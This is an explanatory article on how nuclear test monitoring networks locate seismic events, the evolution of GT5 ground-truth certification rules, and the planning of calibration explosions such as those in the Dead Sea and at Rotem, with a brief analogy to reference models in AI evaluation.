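# Ground-truth events and calibration explosions in nuclear test monitoring, and reference models for automated AI evaluation

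## How a monitoring network locates an event, and why it needs known events

A ground-truth event is an earthquake or explosion whose location, and often time, is known accurately enough from other evidence to test the location a monitoring network computes for it. The evidence may be a surveyed shot point, a mine's blasting log or a dense set of nearby seismometers. Agencies that monitor nuclear tests use these events to measure the errors in the locations they compute and to find the causes.

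The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 provides for a global monitoring network, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The plan calls for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data on request. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna uses the recordings to produce lists of located events. An earlier prototype of the centre ran in the United States. Every known nuclear test since 1980 has taken place underground, so locating tests depends mostly on the seismic stations.

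### From the ground to a bulletin

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward and sends off P waves, which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. Some of the energy also travels as S waves, which shake the ground sideways. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), S waves travel at about 60 per cent of the speed of P waves, so the P wave always arrives first.

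Seismologists also name waves by their paths. The regional waves, recorded within roughly 2,000 km of the source, are Pn, Sn, Pg and Lg. Pn and Sn are P and S waves that travel along the top of the mantle, just under the crust, while Pg stays inside the crust and Lg is S-wave energy trapped there. P waves that reach more distant stations travel deep through the mantle, where the rock varies less from place to place, so their travel times are easier to predict. However, small explosions may produce clear signals only in the regional waves.

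Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe how the IDC's software processes the recordings. It takes seismic data in blocks of about ten minutes, repairs or masks spikes and gaps, and filters out frequencies where noise dominates. It then compares the average signal over the last second or so with the average over about a minute. When the ratio passes a threshold, typically between 3.5 and 6 on the vertical channel of a single station, the software declares a detection. A second routine moves the arrival time by up to two seconds to find the true onset. The software assigns this automatic reading an uncertainty of about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 seconds for a human analyst's reading.

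The software also estimates the direction the wave came from. Many primary stations are arrays, clusters of sensors spread over a few kilometres or a few tens of kilometres. A wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, and these delays give its direction and its apparent speed over the ground. Apparent speed helps identify the type of wave. The software classifies a wave at 11 km/s or more as a distant P wave, one between 5.7 and 11 km/s as a regional P, one between 2.9 and 5.7 km/s as a regional S, and anything slower as noise, though the exact limits vary by station. A single three-component station, which records motion up-down, north-south and east-west, provides no such delays, so the software uses the shape of the ground motion instead.

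The software then groups arrivals at different stations by the event that produced them, a step seismologists call association. Typically, more than 100 earthquakes occur each day and their waves overlap, so the software can attach an arrival to the wrong event, merge two events or split one event into two.

With a group of arrivals in hand, the software solves for latitude, longitude, depth and origin time. It starts from a rough position, predicts when each wave should have arrived, and compares. The difference is the travel-time residual: observed arrival time minus the time that an Earth model predicts. The standard model is a table called IASPEI-91, in which wave speed depends on depth alone. For arrival *i* the software forms

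*r*ᵢ = (observed timeᵢ − predicted timeᵢ) / σᵢ, with σᵢ² = σ²(model) + σ²(measurement),

and adjusts the position and origin time until the sum of the squared *r*ᵢ is as small as it can make it. Directions and apparent speeds enter the sum in the same way. The adjustment stops when a further step would move the event by less than half a kilometre and half a second.

Finally, the calculation produces an error ellipse, an area on the map that should contain the true epicentre (the point on the surface above the source) with a stated confidence, which is 90 per cent at the IDC. The ellipse's size and shape depend on the station positions and the assumed errors σᵢ, which the IDC fixes in advance. If the assumed errors are too small or of the wrong kind, the ellipse will also be wrong, and nothing in the calculation will show this.

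The IDC issues three automatic lists, about one, four and six hours after the data come in. According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, analysts then review every event in the last list, SEL3, discarding the false ones, correcting the rest and adding events that the software missed. The LEB contains every event they save, and the REB contains only the LEB events that meet the IDC's publication criteria.

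Those criteria assign points to each station's measurements. An array's first P wave counts for 1.0 point for its time and 0.4 each for its direction and apparent speed, a total of 1.8. An automatic list requires 3.55 points, so two arrays are enough. The REB requires 4.6, which takes at least three primary stations. Three single stations with one P wave each reach only 4.2. An event can therefore enter the bulletin on very few readings, and small events usually do.

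### Why a precise answer can be wrong

Suppose an explosion goes off midway between two stations, one to the west and one to the east, and the model assumes that the waves travel at 8 km/s. If the model is right, both stations record the wave at the same moment and the computed epicentre matches the true one. Now suppose the rock on the western path is faster than the model assumes, so the wave arrives there 2 seconds early. The location software, which uses the model's speed, places the source 8 km too far west and 1 second too early. This makes the western path 8 km shorter and the eastern path 8 km longer, which accounts for the 2-second difference between the arrivals. Both residuals are zero, even though the mislocation, the distance between the computed epicentre and the known one, is 8 km.

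Adding stations does not remove this error. If each reading has a random error of 1 second, the 90 per cent range for the east-west position is about ±9 km with one station on each side. The true epicentre, 8 km from the computed one, lies just inside that range. With sixteen stations on each side, and every western path still 2 seconds fast, the random errors average out and the range shrinks to ±2.3 km. The computed epicentre is still 8 km off, so the true one now lies well outside the stated range.

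The speed in the example is typical of regional waves. P waves from distant events move across the ground at 11 km/s or more, so the same 2 seconds would shift the estimated epicentre by 11 km or more.

### Long Shot

On 29 October 1965 the United States fired Long Shot, a nuclear explosion of about 80 kilotons, under Amchitka Island in the Aleutians. Its exact position and time were known, and stations around the world recorded the waves. *Does Epicentre Source Bias exist?* (Douglas and Lilwall, 1968) reports that P waves reached stations to the north earlier than the tables predicted, and usually reached those to the south later. Standard methods put the epicentre about 25 km too far north. Seismologists had not recognised this effect before because the computed epicentres of large explosions elsewhere were within a few kilometres of the known ones.

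In one solution, the error ellipse covered 139 square km, but the estimated location was 26 km from the shot point. A circle with the same area has a radius of less than 7 km, so the shot point was almost four radii from the centre of the region that was supposed to contain it.

A computed location can be far off even with data from many stations. *Analysis of Teleseismic Data for the Nuclear Explosion Milrow* (von Seggern and Lambert, 1972) gives a solution from 329 stations, with good coverage in every direction except the southeast. It was wrong by 20.1 km even with the depth held at its true value. When the program also solved for depth, the error grew to 29.6 km and the computed depth was 78 km, although the charge lay roughly a kilometre or less below ground. The error also depends on which stations are used. *An Epicenter Study of the Underground Nuclear Explosion Long Shot* (Espinosa,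 1971) found an error of 17 km with stations out to 105 degrees of arc, nearly a third of the way round the globe, but 9 km with only those inside 35 degrees. Any figure for Long Shot's mislocation therefore depends on the set of stations, the travel-time table and the treatment of depth.

The usual explanation is that a slab of cold ocean floor sinks northward beneath the Aleutian arc, and P waves travel faster in it than in the warmer rock around it. Waves bound for northern stations travel a long way through the slab, so they arrive early. This timing error varied with direction, as in the two-station example, and the least-squares solution fitted much of it by moving the epicentre north. An error equal in all directions would have shifted only the computed origin time.

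### How accurate a location has to be

If a state suspects a test, it can ask for inspectors to search the ground. The treaty's Protocol, printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), limits the search area to 1,000 square km, with no more than 50 km between any two points. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 km. In January 1999, forty technical experts met in Oslo to plan the calibration of the network. The meeting's report, *Recommendations for Seismic Event Location Calibration Development* (1999), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, adopts the inspection limit as the accuracy target for the REB.

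The target is too easy to meet if it limits only the size of the ellipse. Long Shot's ellipse covered 139 square km, about a seventh of the limit, yet inspectors who searched within 18 km of the computed epicentre would have stopped 8 km short of the shot point. The Oslo experts recognised this problem, and in their report they treated realistic error ellipses as just as important as better locations.

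### What known events are for

The simplest use of a known event is to measure location error. An agency locates the event by its ordinary procedure and compares the result with the true location. One event is enough to reveal a large bias, as Long Shot did, but the measured error applies only to that region and that set of stations.

Known events can also correct the error. On 2 October 1969 the United States fired a second and much larger explosion, Milrow, 2.3 km from Long Shot. Von Seggern and Lambert used 73 stations that had recorded both shots to locate each in the standard way. Milrow came out 21.3 km from its true position and Long Shot 22.7 km, in almost the same direction. When they subtracted Long Shot's residuals, station by station, from Milrow's arrival times and located Milrow again, the error fell to 1.2 km. Correcting Long Shot with Milrow's residuals reduced its error to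 0.9 km. This clearly demonstrates that the error came from the paths and that a known event can remove it. However, the case was unusually favourable because the two shots were nearly side by side and the same stations were used for both. The result doesn't show how far from Long Shot the correction would still have worked.

A third use of known events is to check whether the stated uncertainty is accurate by measuring coverage, the share of these events that fall inside their own error ellipses. This takes many events, because a correct 90 per cent ellipse misses the true location one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence of a problem unless it is very large. Out of 100 independent events, about 90 should fall inside, give or take about three by chance. A count of 60 would show that the ellipses are too small.

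Bondár, McLaughlin and Israelsson obtained a count of that order in *Improved Event Location Uncertainty Estimates*. They relocated more than 2,000 events from around the world whose positions were known to within 5 km. Standard location programs treat the error in each reading as independent, but waves that travel through the same rock share the same error, as they did in the sixteen-station example. For 945 of the events, of moderate magnitude, the nominal 90 per cent ellipses contained the known epicentre only about 60 per cent of the time. When the program took the shared errors into account, coverage rose to about 80 per cent, still short of the nominal 90, with little growth in the ellipses. The Oslo report had also found that the REB's ellipses contained the true location less often than they should.

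An agency can improve on one of these measures and fail on another. For example, corrections may halve the typical location error but shrink the error ellipses even more, so that fewer ellipses contain the true location. Suitable events also don't occur everywhere. The Oslo experts doubted that existing data could ever bring the whole world within the 1,000 square km target, so they encouraged calibration explosions to fill the gaps. These are chemical charges fired so that the network's estimates can be checked against them.

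### The same need in automated AI evaluation

An automated AI evaluation is software, often itself an AI agent, that tests an AI model, grades the results and reports what the model can do. It might report a success rate of 62 per cent, plus or minus 3, on 1,000 tasks. The margin reflects the number of tasks, much as the range in the two-station example reflected the number of readings. If the grading software accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, or the instructions given to the model fail to bring out an ability that it has, the fault affects many tasks at once. Adding similar tasks then only narrows the margin around a wrong figure, and repeating the evaluation reproduces the fault. To find it, users need a reference model, which is an AI model whose capability or behaviour they know independently of the evaluation they are checking.

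## Choosing events whose location can be trusted

An event can test a monitoring network only if its location is known from better evidence than the network's own data. A surveyed shot point meets this standard. Most events on the reference lists are earthquakes, however, and nobody can see where an earthquake starts underground. Seismologists therefore label each event by how accurately it has been located, and they have revised the rules for one label, GT5, several times since the 1990s.

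### The GTX labels and the evidence behind them

In a label such as GT5, GT stands for ground truth and the number is a distance in kilometres. The main public list of GT events belongs to IASPEI, an international association of seismologists, and the International Seismological Centre (ISC) in England maintains it. According to the ISC's *IASPEI Ground Truth (GT) reference events*, the true epicentre of a GTX event lies within X km of the stated one with 95 per cent confidence, so up to one GT5 event in twenty may be more than 5 km out. Some catalogues use 90 per cent instead, so the meaning of a label can differ slightly between catalogues.

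The labels come from the prototype of the IDC, where the seismologist István Bondár and his colleagues built a database of known events in the late 1990s. Bondár's Hungarian thesis on precise earthquake location, *Nagypontosságú Földrengés Helymeghatározás* (2015), reserves GT0, GT1 and GT2 for events that independent sources locate or that analysts can tie to a particular mine or quarry to within 2 km. Most underground nuclear tests fall into these categories, as do announced chemical explosions with surveyed shot points.

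Mine blasts are far more common than either. Analysts locate a blast by matching it to the traces it left in satellite images, or by using sensors inside the mine. Some mines share their records. *Ground Truth information from Khibiny mining explosions* (Kozyrev, 2004) reports that a seismological centre on Russia's Kola Peninsula supplied details of more than 1,000 mining explosions under one contract, including the mine, the total charge and whether the shot was above or below ground.

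An image can show where a blast took place but not exactly when. The origin time of a GT1 or GT2 event therefore usually comes from seismic recordings, and seismologists assume that the depth is shallow. Such events are good for testing epicentre estimates but less useful for measuring how long waves take to reach a station, because a computed origin time absorbs any error that all the stations share.

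GT5 events are mostly earthquakes that a dense local network has located. Over short paths, errors in the assumed wave speed cause only small errors in location. A wave that travels 30 km at 6 km/s takes 5 seconds, so if the assumed speed is wrong by 5 per cent, the predicted time is off by a quarter of a second, which corresponds to 1.5 km. Over 1,500 km at 8 km/s, a speed error of 1 per cent changes the predicted time by 1.9 seconds, which corresponds to 15 km.

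Bondár considers the less accurate categories, GT10 and GT25, good enough for building models of the Earth's interior but not for testing them. If a new method is expected to improve locations by 5 to 10 km, an event whose own location is uncertain by 10 km can't be used to check whether it does. Even a GT5 event leaves the measured error uncertain by up to 5 km. When a network places an event 12 km from its GT5 location, the network's actual error could be anything from 7 to 17 km.

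Seismologists can also locate a group of neighbouring events together. Waves from two neighbours to the same distant station follow almost the same path, so the model's error on that path nearly cancels in the difference between their arrival times. Long Shot's residuals could correct Milrow's location for the same reason. Locating events together gives their relative positions very precisely, but the whole group may still be displaced by an unknown distance.

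To remove this shift, analysts need an anchor, which may be one event in the group with a known location, ground movement visible in satellite radar images, the shape of the sea floor or a map of active faults. Bondár and several colleagues published a method in 2008 that instead uses nearby stations around the group, and it supplied 2,275 earthquakes to the ISC's list. An error in the anchor shifts the estimated location of every event in the group, so the events' labels are not independent.

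### The 2004 rule for GT5

Early searches for accurately located earthquakes relied on the global bulletins, which consist largely of readings from distant stations. In 1996 J. J. Sweeney of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California proposed that an event could be located to within 10 to 15 km if it had at least 50 first arrivals and an azimuthal gap, the widest angle around it without a station, below 200 degrees. Two years later he lowered the limit on the gap to 90 degrees for an accuracy of 15 km. Bondár regards this as roughly the best accuracy that distant stations can achieve. Since the treaty's inspection area corresponds to a radius of about 18 km, an event known only to within 15 km is a poor check on whether the network meets its target.

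Bondár, Myers and colleagues studied local networks in *Epicentre accuracy based on seismic network criteria* (2004). They used two explosions with exactly known positions, a calibration shot in the Dead Sea and a munitions explosion in Switzerland, both recorded by many nearby stations. 10,000 times for each explosion, they picked ten of these stations at random, located the explosion with those ten alone and measured the error. This gave them thousands of good and poor networks of different shapes, each with an exactly known location error.

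No condition on the shape of the network could separate all the accurate locations from all the inaccurate ones, so they looked for conditions that would hold 95 per cent of the time. They settled on four, all of which apply to stations within 250 km of the event:

1. at least ten stations;
2. an azimuthal gap below 110 degrees;
3. a secondary gap below 160 degrees;
4. at least one station within 30 km.

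With these conditions, the error at the 95th percentile fell from 10 km to 5 km.

The secondary gap is the widest angle without a station that removing any one station can leave. Suppose four stations lie at 0, 100, 200 and 290 degrees around an event. The widest gap of 100 degrees looks acceptable, but removing the station at 100 degrees widens it to 200. A bad reading at that station could therefore pull the epicentre a long way, with no other station on that side to check it against. A station within 30 km is required mainly to constrain the event's depth.

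The 20,000 relocations are less evidence than they appear to be, because they cover many different networks but the geology of only two places. All relocations of the same explosion also involve the same surrounding rock.

### The 2009 rule and its measure of balance

The 2004 rule had two weaknesses. The secondary gap does not account for timing errors shared by stations close together, so ten stations in one valley can influence the location more than three on the other side of the event. The 250 km radius was also too wide, because it included distances where analysts can mistake Pg for Pn. Pg, which stays in the crust, arrives first near an event, but Pn overtakes it farther out, and the two are easily confused around that distance.

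In *A New Ground Truth Data Set For Seismic Studies* (2009), Bondár and McLaughlin cut the radius to 150 km and added a measure of balance, ΔU. To compute it, sort the directions from the event to its *N* stations, *a*₀ to *a*₍N−1₎, in degrees from 0 to 360. Then compare them with *N* evenly spaced directions, *u*ᵢ = 360*i*/*N*:

ΔU = 4 Σ |*a*ᵢ − (*u*ᵢ + *b*)| / (360 *N*), with *b* = mean(*a*) − mean(*u*).

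The term *b* rotates the even pattern to line it up with the real stations. ΔU is 0 when the stations are evenly spread and 1 when they all lie in the same direction. Wide gaps and tight clusters both raise ΔU.

To choose the limits, Bondár and McLaughlin generated 15,000 random station networks for 47 explosions. With ΔU at or below 0.35, 95 per cent of the calculated locations fell within 5 km of the true one. Also requiring a station within 10 km raised this to 98 per cent, and adding a secondary gap below 160 degrees brought it close to 100. The results are strong, but 35 of the 47 explosions were nuclear tests at a single site in Nevada.

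The ISC applied the rule about twice a year. It picked candidates from its bulletins, located each one again using only stations within 150 km, and rechecked the conditions. More distant stations also had to record each event, because an earthquake recorded only by a local network can't be used to calibrate a global one.

The 2009 rule passes fewer events than the 2004 rule. Bondár argues that losing some good events is better than letting bad ones into the list. He also notes that the rule is meant for filtering bulletins and does not replace close study. Seismologists can locate an event to within a few kilometres, even where the network fails the rule, by re-reading the recordings and using a good model of the local rock.

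### Why more stations could disqualify an event

ΔU turned out to have an awkward property. Take an event with five stations at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. They are evenly spaced, so ΔU is 0. Now add five more stations at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees. Nothing has been lost, and the secondary gap is still 144 degrees. But the formula now compares the stations with ten evenly spaced directions, and six of the real ones are bunched near north. The absolute differences add up to 459 degrees, so

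ΔU = 4 × 459 / (360 × 10) = 0.51.

The event fails the 2009 rule because more stations recorded it.

Gallacher, Garth and colleagues (2025), in *Revising the Seismic Ground Truth Reference Event Identification Criteria*, found the same effect in a real earthquake. A small event in New Zealand in 2018 had readings from 32 stations within 150 km and a ΔU of 0.293, so it was on the list. Another 114 stations were also within that distance. Adding readings from all of them would raise ΔU to 0.465 and disqualify the event, even though the secondary gap would shrink from 127.7 to 120.9 degrees. Deleting readings, accurate or not, could therefore turn a rejected event into a ground-truth event. The problem is worst for dense networks such as Japan's.

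Gallacher and colleagues therefore replaced ΔU with the cyclic polygon quotient, or CPQ. Draw a circle of radius 1 around the event, mark the direction of each station on it and join the marks in order. CPQ is the area of the resulting polygon divided by the area of the circle. With *x*ᵢ = cos *a*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ = sin *a*ᵢ,

CPQ = |Σ (*x*ᵢ *y*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ₊₁ *y*ᵢ)| / 2π,

where the last station joins up with the first. An easier way to compute it by hand is to add the sines of the angles between neighbouring stations and divide by 2π. For the five evenly spaced stations this gives 5 × sin 72° / 2π = 0.757. For the ten stations the angles are five of 1 degree, one of 67 and four of 72, and the result is 0.766. An extra station can only enlarge the polygon or leave it as it was, so CPQ never falls when a network grows.

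CPQ is also almost unaffected by clustering. The New Zealand event has a CPQ of 0.781, and an earthquake in Nevada with badly clustered stations and a ΔU of 0.859 has a CPQ of 0.784. Gallacher and colleagues accept this because the ISC's current location program, ISCloc, handles clustering itself. Like the method of Bondár and colleagues, it allows for shared timing errors, so ten stations in one valley don't count as ten independent measurements. If the program's error ellipse already allows for poor balance, the ellipse can be used to select events, and the conditions on the network need only exclude the worst cases.

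### The test behind the 2025 rule

The argument depends on the ellipse being right. To check this, Gallacher and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment with 133 explosions around the world whose locations were independently known. They relocated the explosions using random sets of five or more stations and obtained 124,811 usable results. About 50,000 other attempts failed because there were too few stations for a stable solution. For each usable result, they compared the true error with the ellipse's semi-major axis (half its longest diameter).

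The new rule accepts an event only if this semi-major axis is 5 km or less. Of the 5,393 explosion relocations with a semi-major axis under 5 km, 151 (2.8 per cent) were more than 5 km from the true location. This is within the 5 per cent that a GT5 label allows.

The paper's figures for how many of all the relocations had an error larger than the semi-major axis do not quite agree. The text gives 11,923 of 124,811, which is 9.6 per cent, but prints 8.8 per cent, which fits the total of 136,011 relocations in the conclusion. A figure caption implies 6.8 per cent. All three are below 10 per cent, so the discrepancy hardly affects the argument. A stricter test is whether the true location lies inside the ellipse itself, and about 87 per cent did, against a nominal 90. The prototype IDC did much worse in the late 1990s, when, according to Bondár, the 90 per cent ellipses in its REB typically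 contained the true location only half of the time.

In the peer reviews the journal Seismica published with the paper, one reviewer objected that a result near 93 per cent was unsurprising, because a confidence ellipse should behave that way. The result supports ISCloc's uncertainty estimates, on which the new rule depends.

More seriously, the test did not cover small ellipses from poor or unbalanced networks, as Gallacher and colleagues acknowledge. Every explosion relocation with a semi-major axis under 5 km had a CPQ above 0.9, which is better than eight evenly spaced stations would give. Yet the new rule accepts a CPQ of 0.4, slightly less than three evenly spaced stations would give. When they included ellipses with a semi-major axis up to 10 km, which brought in networks with a CPQ down to about 0.5, roughly 7 per cent of these solutions missed the true location by more than the semi-major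 axis. This is reassuring, but it comes from larger ellipses than the rule certifies.

An earthquake on a coast might be recorded by 19 stations, one every 10 degrees from north through east to south, with none on the seaward side. Its CPQ of 0.50 and secondary gap of 190 degrees would both pass the new limits. It would fail the 2009 rule on both its secondary gap, which is over 160 degrees, and its ΔU of 0.47. The new rule would exclude it only if the ellipse reflects the lack of stations to the west.

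The three rules compare as follows. A dash means that the rule sets no such condition.

| Condition | 2004 | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations considered | within 250 km | within 150 km | within 150 km |
| Number of stations | at least 10 | – | at least 5 |
| Azimuthal gap | below 110° | – | – |
| Secondary gap | below 160° | below 160° | 210° or less |
| Balance or coverage | – | ΔU 0.35 or less | CPQ 0.4 or more |
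| Close stations | one within 30 km | one within 10 km | one within 10 km, or five that report both P and S |
| Semi-major axis | – | 5 km or less | 5 km or less |
| Depth | – | solved for, not preset | solved for, 35 km or less |

The ISC's current procedure also excludes events of magnitude 6.1 or more and requires a recording from at least 2 degrees (about 220 km) away.

To choose the new limits, Gallacher and colleagues used 47,161 earthquakes from 2018 to 2020 with at least five stations within 150 km. Hardly any with a CPQ under 0.4 or a secondary gap over 210 degrees had a small enough ellipse, so removing these events at the start excluded almost none that would have qualified. In total, 8,742 events met all the conditions, compared with 1,799 under the 2009 rule. The ellipse condition is essential, because when they applied only the limits on CPQ and secondary gap to the explosions,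 93.2 per cent of the locations that passed were within 5 km, below the label's 95 per cent.

### Depth remains untested

A reliable depth of about 15 km rules out an explosion, because nobody can bury a charge that deep. Depth is also the hardest part of a location to determine. At stations some distance away, a deeper source changes the arrival times in almost the same way as an earlier origin time. Analysts can separate the two effects with data from a station nearly overhead. They can also use a station that records both P and S waves, because the delay between the waves depends on distance and not on the origin time.

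The 2025 rule accepts either kind of evidence. Among the 2018 to 2020 earthquakes with no station within 10 km, ISCloc found a depth for 86.6 per cent when five or more stations reported both waves, and for 34.4 per cent when no station did. It used a preset depth for the rest.

These percentages measure how often the program produced a depth, not how often the depth was right. They also partly reflect the program's settings. ISCloc attempts a depth if there is a station within 0.2 degrees, about 22 km, or if five stations within 3 degrees report both waves, and these conditions closely resemble the ones under test. The seismologist Anthony Lomax, who reviewed the paper for Seismica, warned that this kind of dependence would undermine the conclusion. In reply, Gallacher and colleagues described the settings and conceded that they could not benchmark depth, because all their known explosions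 were at or near the surface. The GT5 label on an earthquake has therefore been tested as evidence of its epicentre, but not of its depth.

### Certifying events with the program they will test

ISCloc's developers scaled its error ellipses to 90 per cent confidence by comparing them with the original ground-truth list. The ISC now uses those ellipses to decide which new events join the list, and seismologists use the list to test location programs, including ISCloc. A fault in ISCloc could therefore carry over into the list, and testing the program against the list would not reveal it.

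The circularity is only partial. The locations of the 133 explosions were determined without ISCloc, and the program did well on them, although many were probably on the list used to set the scale. The data also differ, because the ISC certifies an event with stations inside 150 km, while a monitoring network locates the same event mostly with stations hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. A bad reading at one of those distant stations therefore cannot affect the label.

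ISCloc takes its travel times from ak135, a model in which wave speed depends only on depth. If the rock under the coastal earthquake carries seismic waves unusually fast and all the stations are on land, the local solution may be several kilometres off, and its ellipse may not reflect the error. A better model that includes the fast rock would then locate the event correctly but score worse for disagreeing with the label, while a model with the same flaw as ak135 would score well.

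An agency can limit the danger by making its final check against explosions with independent evidence of their locations, and by not using those explosions to produce its corrections. It can also review how its GT5 events were certified and set aside those with stations on only one side. The International Seismological Centre advises using the 2025 rule only with the location program ISCloc and a related one, iLoc, because nobody has tested it with others. ΔU is still a useful safeguard for a program that ignores shared errors.

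### Readings by analysts who know the answer

Arrival times may be biased even when an explosion's location has been surveyed perfectly. An analyst who recognises a signal from an established test site knows almost exactly when it should arrive. If noise hides the onset, the analyst may mark the wiggle nearest to the expected time.

Seismologists have found that readings from known test sites fit the predicted times suspiciously well, which suggests that the predictions influenced the analysts' readings. Some of the agreement may instead arise because large explosions at a familiar site often produce sharp onsets that are easy to time. Seismologists cannot tell from the arrival times alone how much of the agreement comes from each cause.

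Suppose waves on some path arrive 2 seconds earlier than predicted, but an analyst who expects the predicted time marks them only 1 second early. The residual is then half of what it should be, and a correction based on that reading removes only half of the error. A test on other readings by the same analyst will still show an excellent fit, because they share the bias. The bias also makes the old model look better than it is and leaves less visible error for an improved model to remove.

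Researchers used Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test as a fairer check. Pakistan had not tested before that year, so analysts had no earlier explosions from the site to help them predict when the waves would reach each station, and they had to rely largely on the recordings themselves. However, one test is a small sample, and it covers only the paths from one place.

Agencies can apply the same idea to other events by having someone reread the recordings without seeing the predicted times, then comparing the two sets of readings. They should also record who made each reading and what that person knew, because nobody can reconstruct this later from the arrival times.

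### The IASPEI list in 2026 and the places it leaves out

For years the IASPEI list grew slowly. *Reference Event List (GT) for monitoring purposes*, by Lentas, Bondar and colleagues, lists 8,969 events up to 2015, with 917,604 arrival times. The International Seismological Centre's *IASPEI GT update log* shows batches of a few hundred events, the last of which extended the list's coverage to the end of 2020 and was added in March 2023. The ISC then suspended additions at 12,278 events while it prepared the new rule.

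The suspension is over. The ISC released a preliminary version of the new list in March 2025 and sought IASPEI's approval at a meeting in Lisbon that September. By the end of November 2026 the new list had replaced the old one and contained 80,019 events from 1959 to 2022. The ISC keeps the 12,278 older events available as a separate "Legacy" list.

According to the International Seismological Centre's *Preliminary Ground Truth (GT) reference events (Proposed)*, the revision of the IASPEI list added about 75,000 events and kept only about half of the old ones. It removed 3,724 events that no longer qualified and left 2,216 events from the group-location method in the old list rather than moving them to the new one. Two studies that both cite the IASPEI list may therefore have used quite different events, so a careful study states which version it used and when.

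Individual labels can also change. In 2015 the ISC withdrew three Egyptian earthquakes after the seismologists who had contributed them found on closer study that they did not meet the rule. In a list of 80,000 events, the permitted error rate of 5 per cent would leave 4,000 more than 5 km from their stated positions. When a single GT5 earthquake gives a surprising result, a wrong label is therefore a more likely explanation than a flaw in current theories of the Earth.

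The events are also unevenly spread, and are most numerous where seismologists already know the rock best. Nuclear explosions cluster at a few test sites, and Bondár points out that stations more than 20 degrees (about 2,200 km) away record very few chemical explosions. GT5 earthquakes come only from seismically active areas with a dense local network. The 2025 rule adds events in regions that had none before, but it still depends on existing stations.

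An average error can be misleading when most of the events are in well-studied regions. If a network's typical error is 8 km for 900 events in those regions and 25 km for 100 events elsewhere, the overall average is 9.7 km, which describes neither group. Many earthquakes also come in swarms and aftershock sequences. Waves from a thousand aftershocks of one earthquake travel along nearly the same paths, so together they provide roughly one measurement of the model's error. An agency should report its results by region and count each tight cluster as roughly one event.

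In regions with few earthquakes and few stations, no earthquake will qualify as GT5 under these rules. An agency that needs an event with a known location there has to find a mine that shares its blasting records or set off its own explosion.

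## Planning, firing and recording a calibration explosion

An agency that fires its own explosion can choose the place, measure the exact time and set out recorders beforehand. It needs a willing host country, a safe site and a charge large enough for distant stations to record.

### What the treaty provides

Under Article IV, paragraph 68, of the CTBT, each state undertakes to cooperate on measures meant to settle concerns quickly when someone misreads the signals of a chemical explosion, and to help calibrate IMS stations. Part III of the Protocol, in CTBTO's edition of the treaty, sets out these measures in four paragraphs.

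Under paragraph 1, states voluntarily notify the Technical Secretariat, the treaty organisation's staff, of any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more, in advance if possible. The notice gives the location, time, amount and type of explosive, layout and purpose. Under paragraph 2, states report once a year on their other chemical explosions above 300 tonnes. According to *Confidence-Building Measures*, an American commentary on Part III, the United States takes paragraph 1 to mean charges that all go off at once, and paragraph 2 to include blasts with delays between charges, as is common in mining. Under paragraph 3, a state may invite the Secretariat or other states to visit the sites.

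Paragraph 4 allows States to arrange with the Technical Secretariat to fire chemical calibration explosions, or to give it information about explosions planned for other purposes. The paragraph sets no minimum size, which matters because a useful calibration shot can be far smaller than 300 tonnes. The American commentary confirms that the information may concern explosions below that size.

The United States originally wanted these measures to be mandatory for every state. The commentary does not give the US reasons, but it says the exchange would reduce the number of ambiguous events, increase confidence that states are complying, and possibly reduce requests for on-site inspections. Many other states feared that mandatory measures would be too burdensome and doubted that the measures would be very useful. The compromise imposed no legal obligation, although the United States intended to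 provide the information anyway.

An agency therefore can't count on notices from other states to fill the gaps in its list of known events. The treaty also hasn't entered into force yet, so calibration shots have depended on agreements between individual governments and institutes.

### Choosing the place and the size of the charge

The best place for a calibration shot is a region that matters for monitoring and has few events with known locations. The Middle East was such a region in the 1990s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported in March 2000 that the area had few international stations, complicated geology and thousands of seismic signals a year from earthquakes and mines, some of which resembled those from a small nuclear test.

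In November 1999 the Geophysical Institute of Israel fired three charges in the Dead Sea, mainly to calibrate Israel's two IMS stations and its national network. Israel and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the experiment. The charges weighed 500, 2,060 and 5,000 kg, and each hung about 70 m below the surface in water about 260 m deep. Gitterman and Shapira, in *Audio-Visual and Hydroacoustic Observations of the Dead Sea Calibration Experiment*, give the explosions' local magnitudes as 3.1, 3.6 and 3.9. Magnitude is logarithmic, and one unit corresponds to a tenfold difference in wave amplitude.

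Larger charges bring diminishing returns. In the Dead Sea, ten times as much explosive raised the magnitude by only 0.8. If that trend continued, raising it by one more unit would take about 18 times as much, or nearly 90 tonnes. An agency that wants distant stations to record its shot can use much less explosive by firing it where each kilogram produces stronger waves.

### Water or rock

Water is the most efficient medium for a calibration explosion because it transmits the energy well. In rock, much of the energy goes into crushing and cracking the material around the charge.

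The same Israeli institute later set off 25 tonnes of explosive on land, at the Rotem phosphate quarry in the Negev desert, on 21 May 2002. In *Improvement in Detection, Location, and Identification of Small Events*, Gitterman, Pinsky and colleagues report a local magnitude of 3.0 for this explosion, slightly below the 3.1 of the 500 kg Dead Sea shot, even though the charge was fifty times as heavy.

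The soft clay at Rotem seems to explain only part of the difference. Blasts there produced magnitudes about half a unit below the best results from hard rock. But Gitterman and colleagues also compared the two shots with a 25-tonne explosion in hard crystalline rock at Balapan, part of the former Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and found that all three had roughly the same average seismic strength. The comparison covers only three shots in two regions with different geology, so the factor of fifty is a rough guide.

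Rotem's P waves were slightly stronger than those from the small Dead Sea shot and had clearer onsets. Clear onsets matter more than high magnitude for measuring travel times.

### Measuring the time and the position

The Israeli team began with 25 kg trial charges at depths of 70 to 100 m. After these trials, they limited the depth to 70 m and decided to start each detonation at several points, using both electric fuses and detonating cord, a line of explosive that carries the detonation to the charge. They built the 2,060 kg charge from four units and the 5,000 kg charge from six.

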